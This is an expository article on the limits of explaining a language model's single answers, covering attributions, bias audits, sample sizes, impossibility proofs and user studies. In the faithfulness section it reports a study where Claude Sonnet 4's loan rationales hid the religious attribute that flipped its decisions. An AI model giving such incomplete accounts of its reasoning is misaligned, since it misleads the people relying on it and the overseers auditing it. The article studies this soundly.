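# Explaining One Answer of a Language Model and Conveying How the Model Behaves in General

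## What explaining one answer means, and what counts as general behaviour

A language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. People use them to draft letters, summarise records and write code, and some organisations use them to help screen applications for jobs or credit. Someone who depends on an answer may want to know why the model gave it and how the model behaves in general, including whether it treats some groups differently from others, what its developers trained it on, and where it usually goes wrong. People can easily mistake an explanation of one answer for information about general behaviour, and researchers have used proofs and experiments to find out how much of that information such an explanation contains.

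### How a language model produces an answer

*Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the stages in which developers train a model. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict how text continues by processing a very large body of unlabelled text. The resulting base model follows instructions poorly, so developers train it further on pairs of prompts and suitable responses. They then adjust it with human feedback to make the answers people prefer more likely. All these stages shape the model's later answers, but the model contains no index that links an answer to the texts or human judgements that influenced it.

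The text comes out one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each step the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which according to Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the "temperature", a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities. The program then usually draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Suppose a chatbot is about to write a mark out of ten, and only three marks have scores high enough to matter: 2.0 for "6", 1.5 for "7" and 0 for "5". Their probabilities are about 57, 35 and 8 per cent at a temperature of 1, and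 about 72, 27 and 1 per cent at 0.5. Because the draw is random, the same application can get a 6 on one run and a 7 on the next.

Controlling the random draw does not always remove the variation. Commercial services handle requests in batches, and Hydari and Iqbal explain that the make-up of a batch can change the low-level arithmetic, which shifts the probabilities slightly. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these shifts on several kinds of chip. The shifts were negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 and considerable for those between 0.2 and 0.8. An answer is therefore most likely to change on a second try when the leading options have similar probabilities.

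### Local and global explanations

A local explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output for a particular input, while a global explanation is an account of how the model behaves or works across many inputs. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, distinguish them by the data they cover, which is an individual instance for a local explanation and the entire distribution of inputs for a global one. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of research on where training data comes from, adds that a global explanation has to remain true to the overall observations. Terms vary between authors. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, use "explainability" only for the reasons behind specific outputs and "interpretability" for how models operate in general. Research on language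 has tended to favour local explanations, and *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the practical reason that individual predictions are easier to inspect and validate.

Suppose a firm is hiring a data analyst and has a chatbot mark each application out of ten, with an interview for anyone who gets a 7 or more. One applicant has six years' experience in accounts, a recent certificate in statistics and a fourteen-month gap in her employment. The chatbot gives her a 6, and she asks why.

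The firm could reply with a feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. The simplest method deletes one part, runs the model again and records the change. Suppose the probability of a 7 was 35 per cent. If deleting the line about the gap raises it to 60 per cent, the gap scores −25 points. If deleting the certificate lowers it to 20 per cent, the certificate scores +15. More elaborate methods compute how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the input, fit a simple model to the original model's behaviour on similar inputs (LIME), or average a part's contribution over many combinations of the other parts (SHAP). Zhao and colleagues point out that deleting parts one by one treats them as independent and tends to create inputs unlike the data the model normally handles. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied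 Explanations*, notes that scores for single words also miss interactions. In this case, "six years" may matter only in combination with "accounts".

Another possible reply is to show her similar training examples, such as earlier applications close to hers, with the marks they received. Calderon and Reichart describe how similar and contrasting examples can help people speculate about why the model gave one output and not another. This approach is natural when a firm has trained a model on its own marked applications. It is much harder with a general chatbot, because a text's similarity to her application doesn't show that it influenced the mark.

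The chatbot can also give a self-explanation, its own account in words. It may write out its reasoning before giving the mark, which researchers call a chain of thought, or add a rationale afterwards. It may also cite sources, such as a line in the job advertisement that asks for experience in analytics. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) counts such retrieval of documents among the local kinds of explanation. But Ziems and colleagues warn that a model may not have used a document it was given. Citations that a system adds after writing its answer are particularly unreliable evidence of what the model used.

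### Faithfulness

These warnings rest on the idea of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. Sun distinguishes it from plausibility, which is whether people find the explanation coherent and understandable, and from utility, which is whether it helps them reach their goal. People can find an explanation highly plausible even when it is quite unfaithful.

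Self-explanations attract the most suspicion. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that they are not explanations, because they do not accurately reflect the process underlying the prediction, and proposes calling them "exoplanations". That seems too sweeping for chains of thought. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, cite work arguing that on sufficiently complex tasks the written reasoning is necessary to the model's decision. They add that necessary reasoning can still be incomplete. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4 two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation, the model approved one and rejected the other. Both rationales discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, in one case as an insurmountable concern and in the other as outweighed by creditworthiness, but neither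 cited religion as a factor.

### Bias, training history and typical errors

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean a systematic shift in decisions caused by the presence or absence of some attribute, whether or not the shift is unfair. To establish a bias, researchers build matched inputs that differ only in that attribute, run the model on both, and subtract one acceptance rate from the other. In the loan task, the difference for religion was 3.7 percentage points in favour of applicants from minority religions across 2,500 applications, so roughly ninety more decisions flipped in their favour than against them. A single flipped decision could be in their favour or against them, so it does not even show the direction of the bias.

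*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) is the closest hiring study to the example. It completed each of 2,484 anonymised résumés in twelve versions, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, with identical work history, education and skills. Five models, all of older generations, estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent, but the direction varied between individual résumés. In each of the eight combinations with complete data, the share of same-race pairs in which the man received the higher estimate was within about 12 percentage points of half, so in over a third of pairs his estimate was not higher.

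Matching the résumés is also difficult. The male and female versions differed in descriptive words ("decisive" against "empathetic") as well as in names and pronouns. When Keita and colleagues held those words fixed for 300 of the résumés, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models in the recruiter's role, but in only one in the expert's role. Bias also depends on the task. On the decision whether to interview a candidate, every gender effect that Arcuschin and colleagues flagged across seven models favoured women, by 2.8 to 5.1 points. Detecting effects this small takes many cases, so the audit of race in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 24,024 pairs of résumés.

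A model's training history consists of the texts its developers used, the people whose judgements they collected as feedback, the order in which they trained on this material, and the model version that resulted. The developer's records or a search of the training data can establish this history, but linking a given output to particular documents takes special methods. Outputs alone are weak evidence of it. When a follow-up experiment on the model DeepSeek gave different results from the main study, Keita and colleagues could not rule out a change of model version, because they had not recorded which version produced the main study's answers to almost 30,000 applications.

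A model makes a typical error when its error rate is higher on a describable kind of input than on others. Showing this requires a set of inputs of that kind, a comparison set of other inputs, and a standard for what counts as right. Calderon and Reichart describe "diagnostic sets", collections of test cases that researchers assemble for this purpose. If the chatbot miscounts years of experience on 2 per cent of ordinary résumés and on 15 per cent of those with overlapping jobs, overlapping jobs are a typical source of error. It is often hard to find a standard. Years of experience have a correct count, but nobody knows whether the application deserved a 6. Bias is easier to measure in this respect, because researchers can detect a gap between the marks for matched versions without knowing the right mark for either.

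### A true explanation that leaves all of this open

Suppose the firm tells the applicant that she would have got a 7 without the employment gap, and this explanation is completely faithful. It could be true of a chatbot that marks down every gap by the same amount, or of one that marks down gaps only in women's applications. Only matched applications from men would distinguish the two. The explanation also doesn't show whether the penalty came from career advice on the web, from the raters who gave feedback during training, or from somewhere else. If the chatbot mistook parental leave for unemployment, the explanation may help her spot the mistake in her own case, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot makes that mistake once in a thousand applications or every time.

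She could put a man's name on the application and submit it again. A 7 this time would not establish discrimination, because with the probabilities above, resubmitting the unchanged application would also produce a 7 about a third of the time. Keita and colleagues ran a small check of this kind with one model, GPT-4o-mini, and eight résumés. They measured the overlap between two lists of five recommended jobs by dividing the number of shared titles by the number of distinct titles across both lists. The lists for a man and for a woman overlapped by 0.527 on average, and two lists from the identical prompt overlapped by 0.517. Someone who compared only one pair of lists would have seen different jobs for the man and the woman, and could easily have blamed gender for ordinary variation.

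### The case for local explanations

Calderon and Reichart hold that end users, such as clients and customers, need local explanations because they are concerned with the decisions that directly affect them. They say the same of physicians, who treat individual patients. This is reasonable, because an applicant who learns that she lost the interview because of the gap in her work history can explain the gap or correct the record. Knowing about an average difference of 2 per cent in salary estimates would be of little help to her in doing so. Ziems and colleagues likewise value justifications of individual outputs because they let people contest those outputs.

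Calderon and Reichart also argue that local evidence can add up to an understanding of global tendencies. The effect of changing one attribute in one text is a local explanation, and averaging that effect over a dataset, with suitable adjustments, gives a global one. The bias audits above work this way.

How much an explanation of one answer reveals about a model's general behaviour depends on how simple the model is. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, imagine a clinic that decides which patients with chest pain should see a cardiologist the same day. Its scoring rule gives 1 point for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for a raised level of troponin (a blood marker of heart damage) and half a point for age over 65, subtracts 1 for a clear cause outside the heart, and refers the patient at 2 or more. An older patient with an abnormal trace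 has 1.5 points, and a high troponin result brings the total to 2.5, so the patient is referred. Explaining that decision gives staff the general rule, which they can use to work out the next one. In the second half of the scenario, the clinic uses a chatbot, and a doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin result changed. The chatbot replies that this depends on the overall picture, which gives the staff nothing to check against the next patient.

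What the listener already believes also matters. *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs* (Mahon, Ford and Hackett, 2026) includes the listener's beliefs in its definition of a good explanation. An applicant who was sure that the chatbot always ignores employment gaps learns something general from one faithful explanation showing that a gap affected an answer. She learns that the chatbot sometimes considers gaps, but not how often.

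The argument that explanations of single answers add up to a picture of general behaviour holds for controlled changes to the input, but it is much weaker for rationales. In the loan task, the model cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where changing the religion had flipped the decision. Someone who read all the rationales would think that debt ratios decided nearly everything. Accumulating explanations also requires someone to choose and run many cases, and an applicant has only her own. If she suspects discrimination in that one decision, she still needs to know the rates for groups.

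### Ways of testing the connection

Mathematicians can define an explanation exactly and prove which conclusions about other inputs follow from it. Such results hold for every model that meets the assumptions, but researchers need participants to find out how people will interpret an explanation. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) considered it promising to study participants' mental models by having them predict a system's decisions and interviewing them afterwards. Mental models here are people's beliefs about how the system behaves and when it fails.

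Prediction tests can also evaluate the explanation itself. An explanation's simulatability is how well someone who has seen it can predict the model's outputs on other inputs. A high score shows that the explanation is informative beyond the original case, though possibly only for very similar cases. Researchers check a model's statements about its own tendencies by comparing them with independently measured rates of the behaviour. Other studies show users a model's errors, biases or training data directly, instead of explaining a single answer, and test whether users then rely on the model more sensibly. In active learning, where an algorithm chooses which examples people label next, people provide the explanations, and researchers can test whether training a model on them improves it.

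## What mathematics says about inferring general behaviour from single explanations

Suppose the firm's chatbot gives an interview to 60 per cent of the applicants from one group and to 55 per cent of equally qualified applicants from another. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, sets out the standard formula for the number of cases needed to detect a difference of this kind:

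n = (a + b)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here n is the number of independent cases per group, and p and q are the two acceptance rates. With a = 1.96, the test raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there is no gap. With b = 0.84, it detects a real gap of this size 80 per cent of the time (80 per cent power). The formula gives 7.85 × 0.4875 / 0.0025, or about 1,530 applicants in each group. Detecting a gap twice as wide, 60 per cent against 50 per cent, would take only about 385 per group.

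One answer therefore gives almost no information about the gap. An observer might think a group's acceptance rate is equally likely to be 60 or 55 per cent. By Bayes' rule, seeing one applicant from that group accepted would raise the probability of the 60 per cent rate from 50 to 52 per cent, and seeing one rejected would lower it to 47 per cent.

Matched pairs, like those in the bias audits described earlier, can reduce the number a great deal, because they remove the differences between applicants. Only the pairs with two different decisions then count as evidence of a gap. The usual formula for this design, which *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment* applies to two ways of screening cancer patients, is:

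m = [a√d + b√(d − g²)]² / g²

Here m is the number of pairs, d is the share of pairs with different decisions, and g is the gap. To detect a five-point gap, an auditor needs about 155 pairs if d is 5 per cent, in which case every disagreement favours the same group, and about 312 if d is 10 per cent. If the two decisions in a pair are no more alike than those for unrelated applicants, d is 49 per cent and the auditor needs 1,536 pairs, so matching does not reduce the number needed.

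A chatbot's random draws raise d. The applicant in the earlier example had a 35 per cent chance of a 7, so two runs of her unchanged application would lead to different decisions 45.5 per cent of the time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends running each question several times and averaging the results. If the model answers in a single token, the auditor can read off that token's probability and avoid the noise altogether. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise, because doing so changes the behaviour under study.

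Rewording the same application does not produce a new independent case either. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times what it would be if the questions were treated as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small. The figure of 1,530 is therefore a minimum for careful work.

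These calculations use only the yes-or-no decisions. An explanation contains more information, so a good one might in principle replace many cases.

### Three models with the same attribution

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examined what someone can infer from a feature attribution about how a model responds to changes in the input. Their main theorem concerns methods that are both "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if the feature scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a set of reference inputs, the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate contributions from its features, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to a feature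 along a path from the baseline to the input.

A small example shows how much these properties leave undetermined about a model's general behaviour. Suppose three models use only years of experience to output a percentage chance of an interview, and the baseline is five applicants with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years.

| | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years | 8 years | 10 years | Average | Attribution at 6 years |
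|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 30 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 50 | +10 |
| Model B | 80 | 70 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 50 | +10 |
| Model C | 35 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 35 | 50 | +10 |

With only one feature, completeness fixes its score at the output minus the average, which is 60 − 50 in every row. For an applicant with six years, more experience would help under model A but not under model B, and two more years would make no difference under model C. If she read "experience: +10", she would naturally conclude that more experience would help her. Linearity extends the example to models with many features, because a feature that doesn't interact with the others gets the same score as it does here.

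Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any input, some model will combine any chosen pattern of behaviour near that input with any chosen attribution score, provided that the class of possible models is rich enough. The class must include models that follow the chosen pattern near the input and can bend further away, at least in straight segments. The baseline must also contain examples outside the neighbourhood, because the model's behaviour there brings the attribution to the chosen score. Neural networks of moderate size easily meet the condition on the model class. Linear models do not, and for them an attribution does identify the behaviour.

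Suppose someone uses the attribution alone to decide whether a model's output rises or falls with experience. Models A and B have the same attribution, so any procedure must answer "falls" with the same probability, t, for both. It is right about A with probability 1 − t and right about B with probability t. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would for someone who ignored the model and tossed a coin. In the theorem's terms, specificity (the lowest success rate over all models of the first kind) can't exceed 1 minus sensitivity (the lowest success rate over all models of the second kind).

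This is a worst-case result, and ordinary training may never produce such pairs, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages. For one family of simple curves, too simple for the theorem to cover, the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction for between a quarter and a half of the models. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and tested whether attributions could show if raising a feature would increase the output and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that use only the immediate surroundings of the input, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tables but not on the images. These experiments are better evidence about practice than the theorem, though the networks were small by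 current standards and none processed language.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the question is whether changing a feature by up to 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent. Their formula for a single feature implies that five random queries would reveal such sensitivity 92 per cent of the time, without false alarms. For ten features together, they put the number at roughly 20,000 queries. The number needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so repeated querying soon becomes impractical for broad questions. Matched applications use the same idea to answer a narrow question about groups.

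An attribution can also mislead someone who uses it to guess what the training data contained. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects proofs that SHAP, LIME and other popular methods give weight to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome. A hiring model might use the difficulty of each applicant's test to adjust their score. The attribution would then give weight to difficulty, even if past applicants who took the harder test were hired just as often as the rest.

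### What an explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask more generally when an explanation adds information to the answer it explains. They represent the recipient's background knowledge as a class of models that might be in use. Learning the model's answer for one case eliminates every model that would have answered differently, and learning the explanation may eliminate more. They call the explanation informative if it reduces the number of patterns of answers that the remaining models can produce on a random sample of other cases. This is a weak requirement, since ruling out a single pattern in a tiny neighbourhood is enough.

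Common explanation methods are nevertheless uninformative when the class of possible models is complex. SHAP values are uninformative if the model may be a decision tree (a sequence of yes-or-no questions) of any length, because a tree can match any finite set of other answers and still have the required SHAP values. If the recipient knows a limit on the tree's length, the same values become informative. Sensitivity at one point determines how a linear model behaves everywhere, which is why the staff of the clinic described earlier could work out the next referral from its scoring rule. But if the model may also contain wiggles too small to matter on a larger scale, the sensitivity at that point can take any value and rules out nothing about the model's behaviour elsewhere.

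The applicant's explanation, that she would have got a 7 without the employment gap, is what Günther and colleagues call a weak counterfactual, meaning an altered case with a different result. If the model is complex, this shows its answer only for that altered application. A strong counterfactual is the smallest change that alters the decision. It is informative even for complex models, because any smaller change must leave the decision the same. The programs firms use look for a small change that alters the decision, but don't guarantee that it is the smallest.

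Günther and colleagues prove that explanation methods that are uninformative for one case remain uninformative for any finite number of cases. The theorem covers only what explanations add to the answers they accompany, and only conclusions that hold with certainty. It is therefore compatible with Calderon and Reichart's argument, described in the previous section, that local evidence can add up to knowledge of global tendencies. The answers themselves still provide statistical evidence, which is how 1,530 cases per group can reveal a gap. Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations could make some models improbable without ruling them out. Their positive results suggest telling people how simple or stable the model is along with the explanation.

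### Checking explanations from outside

So far the explanations have been honest and correctly computed. But a firm that wants to appear fair has a motive to supply flattering ones, and *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how much data outsiders would need to detect this. In the paper's framework, an explanation consists of a region around the case and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model throughout that region. For a rejected applicant, the region might be "applicants with four to eight years' experience and a gap of more than a year" and the rule "reject". Anchors produces explanations of this kind. Methods based on sensitivities also fit the framework if one treats their explanations as straight-line approximations within a small ball around the case. The framework does not cover Shapley-value methods such as SHAP, because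 they specify neither a region nor a rule.

The auditor sees a random sample of cases with the model's decisions and explanations, but can't choose new inputs. An explanation's local loss is the share of cases in its region where its rule and the model disagree. The auditor picks a threshold, say 10 per cent, and tries to estimate the explainability loss, which is the share of all cases whose explanations have a local loss at or above that threshold. If the local loss is that high for about a third of a firm's applicants, the firm's explainability loss is about a third.

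The number of cases an auditor needs depends on the locality, the share of the population that falls in the smallest region. Checking a rule requires other cases inside its region. If the region holds one applicant in a hundred, a sample of 10,000 will contain about a hundred applicants from it, but if it holds one in a million, the sample will probably contain none apart from the applicant whose decision is in question. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an auditor needs on the order of 1/λ cases, where λ is the locality. With substantially fewer, there is always some combination of model and explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. Their second theorem gives a procedure that succeeds with roughly 1/λ cases.

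The region an explanation covers can be very small when the data have many features. In one example, cases lie on three nested spheres, and the model accepts those on the inner and outer spheres and rejects those on the middle one. Any straight-line explanation of a case on the outer sphere either differs from the model on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. That limit is about one case in 20,000 with 10 features and less than one in a billion with 20.

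The bound applies to outsiders who can only collect decisions. An auditor with access to the model could generate as many cases inside a region as needed, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an audit by a third party with such access is the only option. Even a successful audit would show only that the rules match the decisions, and a firm could still mislead people in other ways. We learn more about general behaviour from a rule that covers many people than from a narrow one, and the broader rule is also much easier to check.

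### Combining many explanations

Scientists who use machine learning often average SHAP scores over a dataset, ignoring their signs, and drop the features with low averages. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) construct a model that depends on a feature even though the feature's SHAP score is zero for every case that can occur. This can happen because SHAP evaluates the model on artificial mixtures of cases, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years' experience, and the model's behaviour on these impossible inputs can cancel out its behaviour on real ones. A low average score for gender would therefore not prove that a hiring model ignores gender.

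The analyst can fix this by shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the scores, so that the dataset itself contains the strange mixtures. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a small average score on the shuffled data does mean that removing the feature has little effect. This also holds for KernelSHAP, the approximation that most people use. The result can only show that a feature hardly matters, not how the features that do matter affect people.

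Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM* (short for "explanation summary"), offer a more constructive approach for text, a framework that turns a general impression drawn from local explanations into a testable rule. A rule specifies which words it applies to and the range in which their attribution scores should fall. Its coverage is the share of all words to which it applies, its validity is the share of those words whose scores fall in the range, and its sharpness measures how narrow the range is compared with the usual spread of scores.

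Zhou and colleagues tried this on a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. In one sentence the word "memorable" had a SHAP score of 0.48, far above the other words, which suggests that the classifier gives strongly positive words a lot of weight. They turned this into a rule that words more positive than "memorable" score between 0.48 and 1. The rule covered 1.6 per cent of words and was valid for only 3.1 per cent of those. To reach a validity of 90 per cent, they had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1, from which a reader learns little more than that such words rarely count against a positive verdict. The belief that words like "the" and "of" score close to zero was correct only 64 per cent of the time.

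Reading more explanations helped less than one might expect. When Zhou and colleagues simulated a person drawing conclusions from ten explanations, only one of the methods they tried produced a rule with a validity above 80 per cent, and that rule was about words like "the". They then built nine rules from 300 sentences. Together, these rules covered every word and had a validity of 89.4 per cent on 1,910 new sentences, but their ranges were so wide that a score picked at random would have fallen within them about three-quarters of the time. The work took about three hours and revealed some unexpected model behaviour, including a tendency to rate ungrammatical sentences more negatively.

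ExSum's advantage is that it replaces a vague impression with a measured one and also measures how poor that impression is. But its rules describe attribution scores, so they inherit the weaknesses of the attributions. A rule about SHAP scores can be perfectly valid even when the scores don't determine the classifier's behaviour, as with models A and B above. The measurements also hold only for texts like those in the sample. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves that no single simplified explanation stays faithful to a model under every distribution of inputs. If the mix of cases changes, as it might from one year's applicants to the next, the cases that the simplification gets wrong can carry more weight.

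It may sometimes be better to explain a model's general behaviour directly, without first explaining single answers. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) compares the difficulty of finding a small set of features sufficient to fix a model's output, either for one case (local) or across a whole dataset (global). Perhaps surprisingly, the global task can be easier. For complex models and a fixed dataset, an efficient algorithm can find a global set from which no feature can be dropped, while the local version is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

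### From attributions to written answers

Most of these results concern models that turn numbers into a decision or a score, and they carry over to chatbots to varying degrees. The sample-size calculation carries over completely because it requires only that someone can count the decisions. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem assumes continuous inputs, but they state that the same proof works for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. A position in a text seems to meet this condition, since it can hold any of tens of thousands of tokens. But a line that someone either keeps or deletes has only two states, and a single attribution can correctly report the effect of deleting it from one application. Attribution also needs a number to explain, such as the probability of a 7, and a three-paragraph answer has no obvious equivalent. Günther and colleagues leave text and language models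 to future work.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a result that does cover language models with random outputs, and explanations of any form. They call an explanation completely faithful if someone could use it to calculate the model's output probabilities for every input, as precisely as they liked. Their inequality, leaving out small terms, is:

expected log-perplexity + length of the explanation ≥ expected complexity of the right outputs

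Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a good model has low perplexity. The complexity of an output is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it from the input. The idea behind the inequality is that a completely faithful explanation would let someone compress the right outputs by storing the explanation and a short code for whatever the model fails to predict. Together, the explanation and code can't be shorter than the shortest possible description of the outputs. If the task is complex and the model is good, the explanation has to be long, and nobody can take in a very long explanation.

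This rules out a short account of everything a chatbot would do, but it allows short, true statements about particular tendencies, such as "acceptance rates differ by five points between these groups". Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application. The inequality is also a weak constraint when outputs are simple. A mark out of ten takes only a few bits to specify, so the inequality sets no useful minimum length for an explanation of a single mark.

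Self-explanations fit these frameworks least well. *Explainability of Large Language Models* defines a local explanation as a simpler function that stands in for the model, but a sentence such as "the gap in your employment raised concerns about continuity" is not yet a function. It doesn't specify which other applicants it covers, how long a gap has to be, or what would outweigh it. An auditor can't estimate explainability loss without a region and a rule, so they would first have to turn the sentence into a prediction about other applications, and two auditors might do so differently.

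However, no fixed formula limits what a self-explanation can contain. A chatbot could write that it takes a point off for any gap longer than a year, and if that were true, the applicant would have learned a general rule from one answer. None of these theorems rules this out. The argument about models A and B still applies, though, because it only requires two models that behave differently to give the same explanation. The loan rationales described earlier, which gave the same reason for opposite decisions, come close to this. Researchers have to measure how often real chatbots give the same reasons while treating other cases differently, because this can't be worked out mathematically.

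## What people conclude about a model from single answers and explanations

A proof can establish which conclusions an explanation supports, but people may draw others. Suppose the applicant for the data analyst's job reads that the chatbot took a point off her mark for the gap in her employment. She may understand the reason, accept the mark, or form a belief about how the chatbot marks everyone else, and any of these can happen without the others. Experimenters test understanding with questions about the explanation's content, and trust by counting how often people adopt the model's answer. To test whether people know how the model behaves in general, experimenters have to ask them about cases they haven't seen.

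Many studies measure only one of these, or ask participants how well they think they understand. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of such experiments in which the results for trust, understanding and task performance were often inconsistent. This may be because the measures capture different things.

### Reading too much into a correct explanation

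Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. Of their 200 UK participants, 79 per cent had little or no knowledge of machine learning. They read about models that predict a person's risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). For 101 participants the model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements, and for 99 it was a decision tree. Both kinds of model are transparent, so the researchers could make sure that every explanation was faithful.

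Each participant saw four explanations, each for a different disease and patient. The two global explanations were the full model and a chart of how much the model relies on each measurement overall (feature importance). The two local ones were a map of how a patient's prediction changes as two measurements vary (a decision surface) and a sentence giving a small change that would alter the prediction (a counterfactual). Participants then judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. Each explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For the importance chart, the statement that participants could not infer was that raising BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk. The chart shows that the model uses BMI but not whether a higher BMI raises or lowers the predicted risk, much as the same attribution fitted both model A and model B in the previous section.

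On statements that the explanation settled, 85 per cent of participants answered correctly with the decision surface, 68 per cent with the importance chart, 53 per cent with the counterfactual and 50 per cent with the full model. Participants were much worse at recognising when they couldn't infer the answer. With the counterfactual, 39 per cent were right, and the paper's regression coefficients imply roughly 20 to 27 per cent for the other three. Random guessing among the three options would give 33 per cent.

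Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people understand most easily are also the most misleading. Their data support this only in part. People did read too much into the two easiest explanations, but they over-read the full model, which was the hardest to understand, at a rate that was not significantly different. Only the counterfactual had a clearly different rate. The evidence on confidence is also mixed. People who over-read the importance chart or the full model were significantly more confident than those who recognised its limits, but there was no significant difference for the other two explanations.

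Some participants may have answered from general knowledge, since a high BMI is associated with a higher risk of diabetes. But people probably misjudge real models in the same way, by using their beliefs about the world to fill in what an explanation leaves out. Participants also tended to assume that the measurements named in a counterfactual were the most important ones. Similarly, the applicant who learns that she would have got a 7 without the gap could easily conclude that gaps affect the chatbot's scores more than anything else.

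### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often think they understand how a bicycle or a crossbow works until someone asks them to explain it. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues studied whether explanations of single predictions create the same illusion about a model.

Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a model's estimate of the risk that the borrower would default. Shading and numbers showed the SHAP score of each feature. Participants could view other requests or invent their own. Forty people took part with a moderator, and 107 took part online without one. At each stage, they rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7.

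| Stage | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing the model in writing | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting the model's output for new cases | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their own test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations raised the online group's ratings, but after the test results the average fell below where it had been before any explanation. The online group had answered an average of 2.66 of the eight test questions correctly and the moderated group 2.85, compared with 1.86 for random guessing. Participants did learn something about the model, but no group took the test without explanations, so the scores don't show how much they learned from the SHAP values and how much from the predictions alone.

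The moderated group behaved like Rozenblit and Keil's participants, whose confidence fell when they had to explain what they knew. The online group's confidence did not change significantly after they wrote a description or took the test, and fell only when they saw their scores. This matters for chatbots because users almost never receive a score for how well they understand one.

People can also underrate their own understanding of a model. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes an experiment in which explanations of a model's inner workings improved people's test results without significantly changing how well they felt they understood it. A firm that asked applicants whether its explanations were clear would therefore learn little about how well they now understood the chatbot.

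### Fluent explanations and apparent ability

*The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) tested whether explanations help people notice a defect in systems that answer questions about pictures. The researchers gave the systems some of the pictures in greyscale, and picked questions that the systems answered correctly in colour and wrongly in greyscale. The 160 participants saw every picture in colour and did not know about the change. Half of them saw only the answers, and the other half also saw an explanation for each. Each participant saw 32 answers and, for each one, gave ratings from 1 to 5, including ratings of how well the system recognised colours, shapes and materials.

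Explanations raised the ratings of colour recognition on the greyscale items from averages between 1.69 and 1.84 (depending on the system and the type of picture) to between 1.93 and 2.36, although the researchers had expected them to draw attention to the problem with colour. The systems could guess plausible colours from the context. One system, shown a grey photograph and asked about the season, explained its wrong answer by mentioning green trees.

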